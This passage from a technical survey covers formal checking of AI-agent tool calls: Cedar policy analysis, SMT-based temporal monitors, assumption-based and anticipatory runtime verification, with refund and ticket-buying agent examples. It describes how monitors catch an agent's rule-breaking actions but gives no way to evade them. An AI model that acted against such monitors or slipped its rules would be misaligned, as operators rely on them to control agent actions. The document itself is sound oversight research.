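The two policies are equivalent for ordinary integers but not in Cedar. With an amount of 0, a discount of −1 and the largest possible total, the subtraction overflows and Cedar ignores the first policy, while the second permits the request. If both policies also require all three numbers to be at least 0, they are equivalent again, because the subtraction can't overflow and the addition overflows only when the refund is too high anyway.

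Completeness takes extra work when policies refer to groups. Users can belong to teams and teams to larger teams, but no team may contain itself, even indirectly. Without this rule, a solver might raise a false alarm by reporting a request in which team A belongs to team B and B to A. Stating the rule for all teams would prevent this, but the formula would then contain "for all", and the solver might run out of time or return "unknown". Cutler and colleagues state the rule only for the finite list of groups and other objects that the policy can refer to, which is enough to exclude such false alarms.

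The translation was first proved correct on paper. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) gives a machine-checked proof for the full language as of version 4.4. It also adds a verified method for turning the solver's answer, which describes infinitely many objects, into a finite example. The whole analysis could not be proved complete without this method. The proof took 505 hours, compared with 158 for the program itself, and it assumes that the solver is correct. AWS runs a Rust version and tests it daily against the verified one.

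### Why 64 bits keep multiplication decidable

The version of Cedar in the 2024 paper allowed multiplication only by a constant, but the current version lets a policy multiply two values from the request. Over unbounded integers, no algorithm can decide all constraints with such products. Cedar avoids this problem because a Long has only 2⁶⁴ possible values, so an algorithm can in principle decide any constraint on Longs by trying a finite number of combinations. Trying them all is impractical, since three unknown Longs already have 2¹⁹² combinations.

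A solver can represent each number by 64 true-or-false variables, one for each bit. It then expresses multiplication as a series of shifted additions, as people do on paper, which gives a formula in ordinary true-or-false logic.

The answer applies only to numbers in this range. Consider the condition

x × x = 109 × y × y + 1 and y > 0

The equation's smallest solution in positive integers is x = 158,070,671,986,249 and y = 15,140,424,455,100. The square of x has 29 digits and doesn't fit into a Long, so the condition is never true in Cedar and a policy with this condition permits nothing. An analysis that reports this is right about Cedar, even though the equation has solutions.

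A decidable question can still take a long time to answer. For example, if a policy requires x × y = n for a fixed number n, with x and y both above 1, the solver has to find two such factors of n or show that there are none.

### Published analysis times

Cutler and colleagues rewrote the policies of three example applications and used the analysis to check whether the new policies were equivalent to the old ones. In the faulty versions, they added an action that made the rewrite incorrect. The table gives median times over 50 runs.

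| Application | Correct: translate + solve | Faulty: translate + solve |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 27.1 + 33.8 ms | 29.9 + 40.9 ms |
| Google Drive | 16.4 + 28.9 ms | 19.6 + 34.9 ms |
| TinyTodo (task lists) | 52.2 + 67.4 ms | 56.2 + 77.3 ms |

Torlak tested eight example applications with between 2 and 15 policies each. In every application, the median query took less than 20 ms to generate and less than 40 ms to solve. All 1,527 queries together took about 23 seconds on a laptop-class processor. They revealed redundant policies, or policies that others made ineffective, in three of the eight applications.

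These times are short enough to repeat the analysis after every change to a policy. But the three applications in the 2024 paper concern roles and ownership and do no arithmetic, and Torlak gives no separate times for arithmetic. So the measurements don't show how long it would take to analyse a policy that multiplies unknown amounts together.

### One request and no history

Cedar decides each request from the policies, the request and a store of data about users and resources. It keeps no record of earlier requests. If the inputs are the same, the decision is the same. Cedar therefore can't enforce a rule such as "refund each invoice at most once", because the second refund call can be identical to the first, and Cedar would have to allow the first and deny the second.

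An application that uses Cedar directly can get around this by putting the history into the data. Suppose it stores each invoice with its total, its current discount and a note of whether the agent has refunded it. The policy becomes

```
permit (
  principal,
  action == Action::"refund",
  resource is Invoice
) when {
  context.amount == resource.total - resource.discount &&
  !resource.refunded
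};
```

The agent no longer supplies the total, so it can't invent one. The path rule works in a similar way. The application computes the set of directories that contain the requested path, keeps a set of confirmed directories, and supplies both:

```
context.ancestors.containsAny(context.confirmed)
```

This works for any directory the user confirms and needs no wildcard.

The rule now works only if the code that maintains these data is correct. If the code records a discount under the wrong invoice, Cedar permits the wrong refund. If two refund calls arrive at once, the code may send both to Cedar before it marks the invoice as refunded, and Cedar permits both. The analysis can prove that every permitted refund equals `resource.total - resource.discount`, but it treats the total and discount as arbitrary numbers and can't check that they match the invoice.

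AgentCore restricts rules further, because its schema allows no new resource types, such as invoices, and `context.input` is the only context available for these rules. (An example in AWS's article on why it chose Cedar also uses the current time, which the schema page doesn't list.) HKU SPACE's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) describes interceptors, custom programs that the gateway can run before or after each tool call. An interceptor could look up invoice A17 and reject a call with the wrong total, but Cedar's analysis wouldn't cover this check because it would be ordinary code.

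### The case for and against the restriction

The main argument for Cedar's design is that people can find mistakes before an agent makes its first call. With Agent-C, an operator may notice contradictory rules only when the agent stops working. AgentCore analyses policies when someone attaches them to a gateway, and rejects them if it finds certain errors, such as a forbid policy that cancels a permit. In an example from AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis*, a developer splits one policy for a photo application into three. The analysis reports that the new set is less permissive, because owners can no longer see their own private photos.

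More expressive languages can't offer this in general. Rego, a widely used policy language, builds on the query language Datalog, and no algorithm can always decide whether two Datalog programs are equivalent. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) describes a tool for Google's Common Expression Language that limits the analysis instead of the language, examining nested data only to a depth the user sets. This limits the computation, but the user has to choose a depth that is large enough.

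The restrictions also make decisions fast. In tests by Cutler and colleagues, Cedar took a median of 4 to 5 microseconds per request in the Google Drive example, and across the three applications it was 43 to 81 times faster than Rego. Some of this advantage comes from Cedar's built-in support for groups, since Rego policies have to include code to compute group membership.

A drawback of the restriction is that it moves the hardest part of some rules into the code around Cedar. A limit such as "at most 500 per refund" fits Cedar well, because everything it needs is in the call. For the two rules about invoices and confirmed directories, the surrounding code has to remember earlier events, choose the latest discount and compute the directories that contain a path. Cedar then only does a subtraction or compares two sets. A temporal monitor such as VeriMon could keep the history and pass its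 results to Cedar, which would reduce the amount of unverified code, but someone would still have to write and check the connection between them.

Even with correct data, the analysis covers only one request at a time. Suppose one policy permits `write_file` only after the user has confirmed a directory, and another forbids `confirm_directory`. No session that starts without confirmed directories can contain a write. Cedar's analysis can show that every call to `confirm_directory` fails, but it still treats writes as possible, because it lets the set of confirmed directories take any value, including values that no session can produce.

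## How Monitoring Modulo Theories joins a temporal monitor to a solver

Cedar's analysis uses a solver on single requests and leaves session history to other code. In *Monitoring Modulo Theories*, Decker, Leucker and Thoma combine an ordinary LTL monitor, which follows the order of events, with an SMT solver that determines which data conditions hold at each event. They presented the method in 2014 for monitoring Java programs and published a longer version in 2016.

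### Rules in two layers

Suppose an agent promises discounts to a customer and later grants them. After it has promised a discount of x, it may not grant less than x:

for all x: always (promise(x) → always not (for some y: grant(y) and y < x))

The inner layer has two data formulas, "promise(x)" and "for some y: grant(y) and y < x". A data formula can contain arithmetic, comparisons, events and its own quantifiers, but no temporal operators, which belong to the outer layer. The quantifier "for all x" must come at the front, and x keeps the same value for the whole session.

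Decker and colleagues replace each data formula by a proposition, a statement that is simply true or false. If A stands for the first and B for the second, the rule becomes

always (A → always not B)

This is plain LTL, so the construction by Bauer and colleagues turns it into a finite-state machine. Here the machine needs only three states:

| State | Neither A nor B | Only A | Only B | A and B |
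|---|---|---|---|---|
| waiting | waiting | promised | waiting | violated |
| promised | promised | promised | violated | violated |
| violated | violated | violated | violated | violated |

The verdict is "false" in the last state and "inconclusive" in the other two.

Whether A and B hold depends on x. When the agent promises 40, A is true for x = 40 and false for every other number. The rule therefore needs a copy of the machine for each of the infinitely many possible values of x. But after any finite number of events, many of these copies are in the same state for the same reasons, so the monitor can treat them as one group.

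### Four events

At each event, the monitor replaces the event names in the data formulas with what happened. After promise(40), A becomes x = 40. B becomes "false", because the agent granted nothing at this event.

| Event | A becomes | B becomes | State for each x afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. promise(40) | x = 40 | false | 40: promised; all others: waiting |
| 2. grant(45) | false | 45 < x | 40: promised; all others: waiting |
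| 3. promise(50) | x = 50 | false | 40 and 50: promised; all others: waiting |
| 4. grant(45) | false | 45 < x | 40: promised; 50: violated; all others: waiting |

At event 4 the monitor has three groups, and it sends the solver two constraints about B for each. For the group x = 50 they are

x = 50 and 45 < x

x = 50 and not 45 < x

Only the first has a solution, so B is true for this group and its machine moves to "violated". For x = 40, only the second has a solution. For the remaining numbers, both have solutions, so the monitor splits this group into numbers above 45 and numbers up to 45. Both parts stay in "waiting" because nobody promised these amounts, and the monitor can merge them again.

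Because the rule begins with "for all x", the overall verdict is the worst verdict among the groups. This verdict is inconclusive after the first three events and false after the fourth.

The groups form a binary tree. Each inner node holds a constraint such as x = 40, with one branch for the numbers that satisfy it and another for those that don't. Each leaf holds a machine state. MonPoly would store the promised amounts 40 and 50 in a finite table, whereas the tree can also represent an infinite set, such as "all x above 45", with a single constraint.

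The 2014 version allows only "for all" at the front. The later one also allows "for some", which is useful for examining a log. For example, this rule says that the agent read the details of only one customer:

for some c: always (for all k: read_details(k) → k = c)

After the agent reads Ana's details, the rule can hold only for c = Ana. If the agent then reads Ben's details, the rule fails in every group. With "for some", the overall verdict is the best verdict from any group, so it is now false.

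### Comparing values from different events

Gianola and colleagues criticise this logic because, in their words, "variables cannot be compared across states". It is true that it has no expression like next(d) for a variable's value at the next event. But a quantified variable can hold the old value until the new one arrives. The rule that a discount d never falls, which LTLf modulo theories writes as next(d) ≥ d, becomes

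for all x: always (d = x → next (d ≥ x))

At each event d equals exactly one x, and for this x the formula compares the old value with the new one. (The machine's verdicts refer to infinite continuations, so there is always a next event.) Two of Decker and colleagues' own examples use this method. One requires a counter c to increase by exactly 1 at each step. The other limits the average speed between two observations, with s as the position and t as the time:

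for all x and y: always ((s = x and t = y) → next (s − x < vmax × (t − y)))

The events don't have to be neighbours. A version of the refund rule does a subtraction with values from three events that may lie far apart:

for all i, t and d: always (invoice(i, t) → always (discount(i, d) → always not (for some a: refund(i, a) and a ≠ t − d)))

After a second discount, this version requires a refund to match both discounts, while the MonPoly rule with "once" accepts a refund that matches either. If the discounts differ, this version rejects every refund. The rule's author can fix this by ending each restriction at the next discount on the same invoice. A separate rule has to forbid refunds on invoices that the agent never read.

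Some comparisons are harder to express with a variable at the front. Suppose the discount can go up and down, and the rule requires it to rise at some step between each complaint and the next. With next(d), an author can write "next(d) > d" wherever the rule needs it. A variable at the front has one value for the whole session, but the discount may rise from 20 after the first complaint and from 35 after the second. The logging program can solve this by recording the previous discount with the current one, so the comparison involves only one event. The criticism therefore applies to rules of this kind, not to all comparisons across events.

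Gianola and colleagues also object that the logical model can change at every event. In Decker and colleagues' logic, arithmetic keeps its usual meaning, while everything that comes from observation can change. This suits events, since a refund at one step shouldn't still count as happening at the next, but it suits facts less well. If total(i) is a function that the log supplies, invoice A17 may have a total of 12,000 at one event and 15,000 at another. A rule author can require totals to stay the same, but the monitor then reports a change as a violation instead of assuming that none will happen.

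### The cost of the solver calls

The temporal part of the monitor needs little computation. Once the machine is built, each step takes one lookup per group in a small table. In the example, the four events take 2, 3, 3 and 4 lookups, or 12 in total. The published algorithm also makes two solver calls for each data formula and group, which adds 6, 8, 10 and 12 calls, or 36 in total. An implementation could skip many of these calls, such as those where a data formula is simply "false".

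The number of steps per event grows at most linearly with the size of the tree, but it can double with each additional data formula in the rule. This limit doesn't include the time the solver takes on each constraint.

Decker and colleagues implemented the method in jUnitRV, a monitoring tool for Java, with Z3 as the solver. They also wrote a simple solver that handles only equalities between numbers such as object identifiers. They ran small test programs for up to 10,000 monitoring steps on an Intel i5 processor.

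| Property | Requirement | Solvers |
|---|---|---|
| mutex | no other process uses a resource while one has locked it | Z3 and the simple solver |
| iterator | the program checks that a list has another element before fetching it | Z3 and the simple solver |
| server | some server thread answers each request | Z3 |
| server2 | a version of "server" without "some" | Z3 and the simple solver |
| counter | a number increases by 1 at each step | Z3 and the simple solver |
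| velocity | the average speed since the last observation stays below a limit | Z3 |

In every test, the time per step stayed constant as the log grew. The slowest properties were "server" and "velocity", because their constraints were the hardest for Z3. "Velocity" took 4.2 ms per step, or 42 seconds for 10,000 steps. At that rate, monitoring an agent session with 1,000 tool calls would take about 4 seconds.

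The simple solver was about 100 times faster than Z3. Since the LTL machine does the same work with either solver, this suggests that it accounted for at most about 1% of the time with Z3. Decker and colleagues give three reasons for the difference:

- The simple solver can use hash sets, because it only has to compare identifiers.
- The constraints change little from one step to the next. The simple solver reuses its earlier results, but Z3's programming interface was too limited for this.
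- Each call from Java to Z3 takes extra time, because Z3 is not a Java program.

The trees in these tests never exceeded size six, so the constant time per step doesn't show how the monitor performs with many different values. If an agent promises 1,000 different discounts, the example rule has 1,001 groups, and the published algorithm makes about 4,000 solver calls at the next event. MonPoly could compare the granted discount directly with the 1,000 stored numbers. Storing only the highest promise would be enough for this rule, because a grant that breaks a lower promise also breaks the highest one, but the algorithm has no step to detect this.

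When a rule mixes "for all" and "for some" at the front, the algorithm finds the verdict by removing the variables from the tree one at a time, which creates new constraints that contain "for all". These are usually much harder to solve than constraints without it, and for some theories they make the problem undecidable. The jUnitRV implementation therefore accepts only "for all" at the front. In the general method, a program can calculate the verdict separately from the monitoring, for example once at the end of a log.

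The method also requires a theory in which the solver can always find an answer. This excludes some rules that MonPoly can check easily, such as one that multiplies a percentage p by a total t. Both p and t are variables at the front of the rule, and the tree must also cover all the values that don't appear in the log. For those groups of values, the solver receives a product of two unknowns, and over the integers it may return "unknown".

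### Contradictions that the propositions hide

The LTL machine treats propositions as independent, even if the data formulas behind them are not. Take an offer x that is above 5 now but must be below 3 when the customer accepts it:

for all x: always ((offer(x) and x > 5) → eventually (accept(x) and x < 3))

No session in which the agent offers 8 can obey this rule, because 8 will never be below 3. A monitor that considered the numbers in all possible continuations would return "false" right after the offer. But the machine is built from

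always (P → eventually Q)

and in plain LTL, Q can always become true later. At each new event, the solver finds that Q is false for x = 8. It receives only the constraints for the events so far and never has to determine whether Q could be true at a future event. The verdict therefore stays inconclusive however long the session lasts.

The replacement can delay or prevent a final verdict, but it can't produce a wrong one. If the machine returns "false", no later combination of true and false propositions could satisfy the rule, including any that actual numbers can produce. Decker and colleagues acknowledge that their monitor doesn't always give the earliest possible verdict, even if the LTL machine does. Their correctness proof doesn't rule out the delay, because it defines the meaning of a rule through the same replacement. Agent-C can detect some of these contradictions earlier, since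 its solver also checks possible future calls.

As with MFOTL, no algorithm can remove the delay for every rule, because a monitor that always gave the earliest verdict would also decide satisfiability. Decker and colleagues note that satisfiability is undecidable for LTL with data even if the rules can only compare identities. Gianola and colleagues' third criticism is that the method comes with no decidable fragments, which are restricted classes of rules for which an algorithm always finds the answer. The monitor can reach its own verdicts without them, because each step finishes if the theory is decidable, but they are necessary when a monitor has to reason about all continuations.

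### Earlier verdicts from a model of the system

A monitor can also reach verdicts earlier if it has a model of the system that limits what can happen next. The monitor NuRV already used such models for systems with finitely many states. *Assumption-Based Runtime Verification of Infinite-State Systems* (Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta, 2021) extends NuRV to systems with infinitely many states, such as those with integer or real variables. The paper gives the example of a water tank whose temperature rises by 10 to 20 degrees per step while the heater is on, up to 100, and falls by 10 to 20 degrees per step while it is off, down to 0. Once switched on, the heater stays on unless a fault turns it off permanently. The monitor receives the temperature and the command to switch on, but not whether the heater is on or has failed.

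The rule requires the water to eventually reach 100 degrees after every command to switch on. Suppose the command comes at 0 degrees, and the next temperatures are 20 and 10. Without the model, the verdict is inconclusive because the water could still heat up. With the model, the monitor can infer a fault from the drop. The fault is permanent, so the water will never reach 100 and the verdict is false.

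If the rule instead allows only seven steps, the heating rates also matter. A tank below 40 degrees after four steps can gain at most 60 in the remaining three, so it can't reach 100 in time. The monitor reports this three steps before the deadline.

NuRV represents all the states the system could be in by a formula, which Cimatti and colleagues call a belief state. It keeps one belief state for runs that satisfy the rule and one for runs that violate it, and updates both after each observation. If the tank is at 20 degrees with the heater off, the next temperature t′ satisfies

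for some t: t = 20 and −20 ≤ t′ − t ≤ −10

A procedure called quantifier elimination removes the old temperature and leaves 0 ≤ t′ ≤ 10. The monitor then adds the observed value, t′ = 10. Finally, a model checker, a program that examines all possible runs of a model, determines for each belief state whether any run can continue from it.

| Some run satisfies the rule | Some run violates the rule | Verdict |
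|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | inconclusive |
| yes | no | true, if the model is right |
| no | yes | false, if the model is right |
| no | no | the observations contradict the model |

These calculations take much longer than a few solver calls. For the two tank rules and three observations, a version that updates the belief states at every step took about 13 seconds on a laptop. A faster version took 0.9 seconds. It reuses earlier solver work and first searches for runs up to a limited length, so it rarely needs the full model checker. The faster version was about ten times as fast on most of the 55 common patterns of temporal rules tested.

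The method can still fail to find an answer, because some runs of an infinite system never repeat and NuRV's model-checking methods can't find them. The belief states can also grow without limit. For another kind of monitor that uses assumptions, *Symbolic Runtime Verification for Monitoring under Uncertainties and Assumptions* (2022) finds that bounded memory is enough for exact verdicts with true-or-false values alone or with linear algebra alone, but not with both together.

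For an agent, the model could describe its tools. Suppose that in the model, the shop's discount tool cannot lower a discount, and the rule is that the discount must at some point be exactly 50. If the agent grants 60, a monitor with this model reports that the rule will never hold. But if the actual tool does allow reductions, the agent can still lower the discount to 50 and obey the rule. When it does, NuRV's verdict changes from "false" to "the observations contradict the model" and stays that way for the rest of the session.

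## A ticket-buying agent whose rule can no longer be met

NuRV needs a model of the shop's discount tool before it can report that a rule will never hold. In other cases, the rule and the data seen so far are enough. Gianola and colleagues give the example of an agent that looks for the cheapest ticket to a concert. A marketplace offers tickets one at a time, and the agent keeps one bookmarked. The user also wants the agent to end up with ticket T123, which costs 100 euros. Once the marketplace offers a ticket for 95 euros, the agent can never satisfy both wishes. An anticipatory monitor reports this at once, while a monitor that checks only the past might not report it until the session ends.

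### The rule and the four verdicts

Let t be the ticket on offer at an event, b the ticket the agent has bookmarked, and prev(b) the one it had bookmarked at the event before. The functions "price" and "concert" give the price and the concert of each ticket. The rule for choosing a ticket has two parts:

change: (concert(t) = mine and (prev(b) = none or price(t) < price(prev(b)))) → b = t

keep: (concert(t) ≠ mine or (prev(b) ≠ none and price(t) ≥ price(prev(b)))) → b = prev(b)

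The agent starts without a bookmark, and both parts must hold at every event from the second one on. The formula for the user's other wish is "eventually always b = T123". On a finite trace, this means b is T123 at the last event.

Gianola and colleagues print > instead of ≥ in the "keep" part, but say in a footnote that the agent keeps its bookmark if the prices are equal. With >, neither part applies to a tie, so the agent could then bookmark any ticket. If the marketplace offered the 95-euro ticket a second time, the agent could switch to T123 without breaking the rule.

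An anticipatory monitor gives one of four verdicts after each event:

| Verdict | Does the trace so far obey the rule? | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| permanently satisfied | yes | every continuation obeys the rule |
| currently satisfied | yes | some continuation violates it |
| currently violated | no | some continuation obeys it |
| permanently violated | no | no continuation obeys it |

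In their monitors for infinite traces, Bauer and his co-authors used a single verdict, "inconclusive", for the two middle cases. An agent session can end after any event, so it is useful to know whether the rule would hold if the agent stopped now.

The following table gives the verdicts for the two wishes separately and together. All the tickets are for the right concert.

| Event | Offer | Bookmark | Cheapest ticket | Ends with T123 | Both |
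|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | none | currently violated | currently violated | currently violated |
| 2 | T7 for 120 | T7 | currently satisfied | currently violated | currently violated |
| 3 | T123 for 100 | T123 | currently satisfied | currently satisfied | currently satisfied |
| 4 | T8 for 110 | T123 | currently satisfied | currently satisfied | currently satisfied |
| 5 | T5 for 95 | T5 | currently satisfied | currently violated | permanently violated |

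The rule about the cheapest ticket starts as "currently violated" only because the formula requires a second event. At event 5, neither wish is permanently violated on its own, because the agent has chosen correctly so far and could still return to T123 if it could ignore prices. But the two wishes can no longer be met together. Keeping T123 at event 5 would not have helped, because the agent would then have broken the rule about the cheapest ticket. The verdict therefore means that the user has to give up one of the two wishes, not that the agent made a mistake.

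The verdict "permanently satisfied" does not appear in the table, but a rule that the agent must bookmark T123 at some point would get it at event 3. The verdict is also useful for detecting suspicious behaviour. In *Monitoring Arithmetic Temporal Properties on Finite Traces*, Felli, Montali and colleagues (2022) monitor online auctions for bidders who drive up the price on the seller's behalf. One of their patterns is a bid at least 20% above the last one, made after a long pause. Once a bidder has done this, the pattern is permanently satisfied for that bidder.

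### Working backwards from success

A smaller rule shows how a monitor can find these verdicts. A value x must rise at every event and at some point equal 10:

always (next(x) > x) and eventually (x = 10)

As before, "next(x) > x" always holds at the last event. Once the first value has arrived, an automaton for the temporal part needs three states. It is in "waiting" if the values have risen so far but none was 10, in "reached" if they have risen and one was 10, and in "failed" if some value was not greater than the one before it. The trace so far obeys the rule exactly when the automaton is in "reached", the only accepting state.

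Checking whether a path leads from the current state to an accepting one is enough in a monitor without data, but it gives wrong answers here. After the values 3, 7 and 12, the automaton is in "waiting", which has an arrow to "reached". To follow that arrow, the next value would have to be both above 12 and equal to 10, which is impossible. Felli and colleagues show the same problem with a rule that x never falls and at some point equals 2. For the values 0, 1, 3 and 4, their automaton stays in one state, while the correct verdict changes from "currently violated" to "permanently violated" at the 3.

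The monitor therefore also needs a condition on x. Gianola and colleagues compute it backwards from the accepting states. If one more event is to take the automaton from "waiting" to "reached", the next value y must satisfy

for some y: y > x and y = 10

Quantifier elimination, which NuRV also uses, turns this into an equivalent condition without y, namely x < 10.

With two more events, the automaton stays in "waiting" after the first and must then satisfy the condition just found:

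for some y: y > x and y ≠ 10 and y < 10

If x can be any rational number, there is always a y between x and 10, such as their midpoint, so the result is again x < 10. Going back another event would repeat the same calculation, so the monitor can stop. In the state "waiting", the rule can still be met if and only if x < 10. After 3 and 7 the verdict is "currently violated", and after 12 it is "permanently violated".

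For the other two verdicts, the monitor makes the same calculation backwards from the states that are not accepting. In the state "reached", the next value can always be too low, so this condition is always true and the verdict is "currently satisfied". The complete procedure is as follows:

1. Build the automaton for the rule.
2. For each state, compute the condition under which an accepting state is reachable, and the condition under which a non-accepting one is.
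3. At each event, move the automaton to its next state.
4. If this state is accepting, test whether the current values still allow a violation. If it isn't, test whether they still allow success.

The monitor can save the automaton and the conditions and reuse them for other traces. At each event, it then only has to take one step in the automaton and evaluate a formula with known values. The method of Decker and colleagues, by contrast, calls a solver at every event and can still miss contradictions between present and future values.

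### The condition for the ticket

The same calculation works for the ticket rule. Let b be the current bookmark, and assume that T123 is for the right concert and that the agent has followed the rule so far. If one more event is to end with T123, the next offer t′ and the next bookmark b′ must satisfy

for some t′ and b′: (the step from b to b′ follows "change" and "keep") and b′ = T123

This is possible in three cases:

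- b is already T123, and the agent keeps it.
- The agent has no bookmark yet, and the marketplace offers T123.
- The price of b is above 100, and the marketplace offers T123.

The calculation stops here because going back one more event adds no new case. Prices of bookmarked tickets never rise, so if the next bookmarked ticket costs more than 100, the current one must also cost more than 100, unless no ticket has been bookmarked yet.

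At event 2 of the example, the bookmarked ticket costs 120 euros, so the rule can still be met. At event 5 it costs 95, and none of the three cases applies. A different ticket for exactly 100 would have had the same effect, because the agent keeps its bookmark on a tie.

Eliminating "for some t′" is harder for tickets than for numbers. There is always a number below 95, but whether there is a ticket priced below 95 depends on the marketplace, and the tickets seen so far may not include one. Gianola and colleagues solve this by letting a continuation add new tickets with any prices and concerts, but not change the facts about tickets the agent has already seen. The monitor can therefore treat any ticket compatible with the known facts as one that could still appear, which lets it eliminate the quantifier using a method from mathematical logic called model completion.

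The verdict "permanently violated" also depends on the assumption that facts stay fixed. If the seller later cuts the price of T123 from 100 to 90 euros, the agent can bookmark it after all, and the verdict was wrong. Gianola and colleagues mention such price changes as future work. Until then, an operator whose marketplace changes prices would have to record each price as a variable that can differ from event to event, which might make the rule harder to monitor.

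### Calculations that never stop

The calculation for the rising values ended quickly because x < 10 led back to x < 10. If x must be a whole number, or if each value must be exactly one more than the last, x < 10 no longer leads back to itself.

| Further events until 10 | next(x) > x, rationals | next(x) > x, integers | next(x) = x + 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x < 10 | x < 10 | x = 9 |
| 2 | x < 10 | x < 9 | x = 8 |
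| 3 | x < 10 | x < 8 | x = 7 |
| 4 | x < 10 | x < 7 | x = 6 |

In the third column, two rises are possible only if a whole number lies between x and 10, so x must be below 9. Each further event lowers the limit by one. In the last column, each step gives a single new value. Both lists never end, so the monitor never finishes its preparation.

For the integers, the later conditions add nothing, because every number below 9 is also below 10. A program that discarded conditions covered by earlier ones would stop after the second row. But the published method merges only equivalent conditions, and x < 9 is not equivalent to x < 10. In the last column, even that improved program would continue, because no value in the list covers another. The answer over the integers is "x is at most 9", but the method adds one number at a time and never produces this summary.

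A different method can still work for the integers. Felli and colleagues calculate forwards from the current event, and prove that a monitor can always find the verdict if a rule compares integers only by order or equality. They start from the actual value of x. If x is 7, only 8 and 9 lie between it and 10, and beyond a certain distance the monitor can treat all larger differences alike, which leaves a finite number of cases. However, the monitor has to repeat the calculation for each new value instead of preparing one condition in advance.

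An operator could also treat whole numbers as rationals and accept that some verdicts will come late. Suppose x is 9 and must rise twice more, reaching 10 the second time. No whole number lies between 9 and 10, but 9.5 does, so the monitor would report that the rule can still be met. Its permanent verdicts remain correct, because every trace of whole numbers is also a trace of rational numbers.

Felli and colleagues prove that no method of anticipatory monitoring works for every rule with linear arithmetic, which includes addition. Their proof uses a two-counter machine, a simple computer whose program can add 1 to a counter, subtract 1 from it, or test whether it is zero. With enough time, such a machine can carry out any computation, and no algorithm can always predict whether it will reach a given line of its program.

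A rule can describe this machine with three variables: x and y for the counters and s for the current line. If line 4 adds 1 to x and continues at line 5, the rule permits the step

s = 4 and next(s) = 5 and next(x) = x + 1 and next(y) = y

The rule requires every step to be one of the machine's steps and s to eventually equal the given line. A monitor that could always determine whether some continuation obeys this rule could also predict what the machine does, which is impossible. The rule only needs adding and subtracting 1 from event to event and a test for zero, not products or fractions.

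Monitoring can be undecidable even when satisfiability is decidable. This happens with integer rules that can only require a minimum difference, such as "each offer is at least 5 below the last". An algorithm can determine whether some trace satisfies such a rule. But a monitor also has to determine whether a continuation could violate it, which requires reasoning about the opposite condition, "less than 5 below the last". Felli and colleagues show that rules built from these opposite conditions can again describe counters, so no monitor can reach the correct verdict in every case.

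### Rules for which a monitor always finds the verdict

Some restrictions on the rules guarantee that the calculation ends. As with satisfiability, the simplest is to compare values only within a single event. Felli and colleagues show that the automaton alone is enough under this restriction, even if the rule uses linear arithmetic.

If a rule compares values from different events, one of the following restrictions can help:

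| Restriction | A rule or function inside it | One outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Order comparisons with acyclic references | each new bookmark is cheaper than the last | each new bookmark is at least 5 euros cheaper |
| Locally finite theory | partner(t), where partner(partner(t)) = t | reissue(t), with no such law |
| Bounded lookback | next(a) = t − d | next(x) > x |

**Order comparisons with acyclic references.** In this class, a rule can look up data and compare numbers by order or equality, as in price(t) < price(prev(b)), but it can't add them. "Acyclic" means that a chain of lookups can't return to the kind of data it started from. Tickets lead to concerts and prices, and concerts might lead to venues, but none of these leads back to tickets. A rule with finitely many variables can therefore form only finitely many expressions, such as price(t) and venue(concert(t)). No lookup can start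 from a number, and the numbers must be rationals. The ticket rule belongs to this class, but it wouldn't if each new bookmark had to be at least 5 euros cheaper, because the comparison would then contain an addition.

**Locally finite theories.** Suppose tickets come in pairs, and partner(t) is the other ticket in the pair. This function maps tickets to tickets, so it isn't acyclic. But the partner of a ticket's partner is the ticket itself, so applying the function repeatedly can only give t or partner(t). A theory is locally finite if applying its functions to any finite set of variables, however many times, gives only finitely many different results. Now let reissue(t) be the ticket that replaces t after an exchange. A replacement can itself be exchanged, so reissue(t), reissue(reissue(t)) and so on may all be different, and the theory isn't locally finite. Gianola and colleagues prove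 the result for rules without arithmetic, and add that a rule may also compare numbers by order under the same conditions as in the acyclic case.

The **bounded lookback** restriction allows addition but limits how far values can depend on each other. To check it, one draws a point for every variable at every event, connects two points if they occur in the same comparison, and merges them if an equation sets their values equal. The rule has bounded lookback if there is a number K such that no path without repeated points is longer than K, however long the session is.

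In the table's example, the amount a at one event must equal the total t minus the discount d at the event before. Each comparison connects three points, and no point belongs to two comparisons, so no path has more than two steps. For next(x) > x, each value is connected to the next, so the path grows with every event. The ticket rule is also outside this class, since each cheaper ticket adds a comparison with the one before. It is solvable only because it belongs to the first class.

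Felli and colleagues give one more class of rules, for integers. These rules may compare remainders, for example to require that two dates fall on the same day of the week. They may also test whether a variable is less than or greater than a constant, but they may compare two variables only by equality or by remainder.

### The refund rule and refunds in instalments

The refund rule a = t − d contains a subtraction, so it isn't an order comparison. Whether it has bounded lookback depends on where the total and the discount come from. If both are fixed facts in the shop's database, the rule is

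always (tool = refund → a = total(i) − discount(i))

where i and a are the invoice and the amount in the current call. The comparison involves only this event, so the rule has bounded lookback and a monitor can always find the verdict.

If the agent grants discounts during the session, discount(i) changes, which the logic of Gianola and colleagues doesn't allow. The logic also has a fixed number of variables, so it can't store a separate discount for every invoice if the number of invoices is unlimited. The shop can avoid both problems if the refund call also includes the total and the discount, and another monitor compares them with earlier events, as in the two-phase version for DejaVu.

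But anticipation doesn't help with the refund rule. It is a safety rule, meaning that no later event can repair a violation, and Winkler, Klassen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces (Extended Version)* that such a rule is never "currently violated". The refund rule is currently satisfied until the agent makes a wrong refund, and permanently violated from then on. MonPoly also reports the violation at that refund.

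This changes if the shop pays refunds in instalments. Let s be the sum paid so far and a the latest instalment, both in whole cents. Instalments can't be negative, and at some point the sum must be exactly 10,500:

always (next(s) = s + next(a) and next(a) ≥ 0) and eventually (s = 10,500)

| Event | Instalment | Sum | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,000 | 6,000 | currently violated |
| 2 | 4,000 | 10,000 | currently violated |
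| 3 | 600 | 10,600 | permanently violated |

A monitor that examines each payment before the agent makes it can stop the third one. Trace checking would not stop it, because the sum is wrong both before and after that payment.

The instalment rule lies outside the classes above. It uses addition, and each sum depends on the one before, so the path of comparisons has no limit. The backward calculation still stops, because the condition on s eventually repeats. With one more event, the sum can reach 10,500 if s ≤ 10,500. With two more events, the next sum has to be below 10,500, so s ≤ 10,499. With three more events, the condition is again s ≤ 10,499, because an instalment of 0 leaves the sum unchanged.

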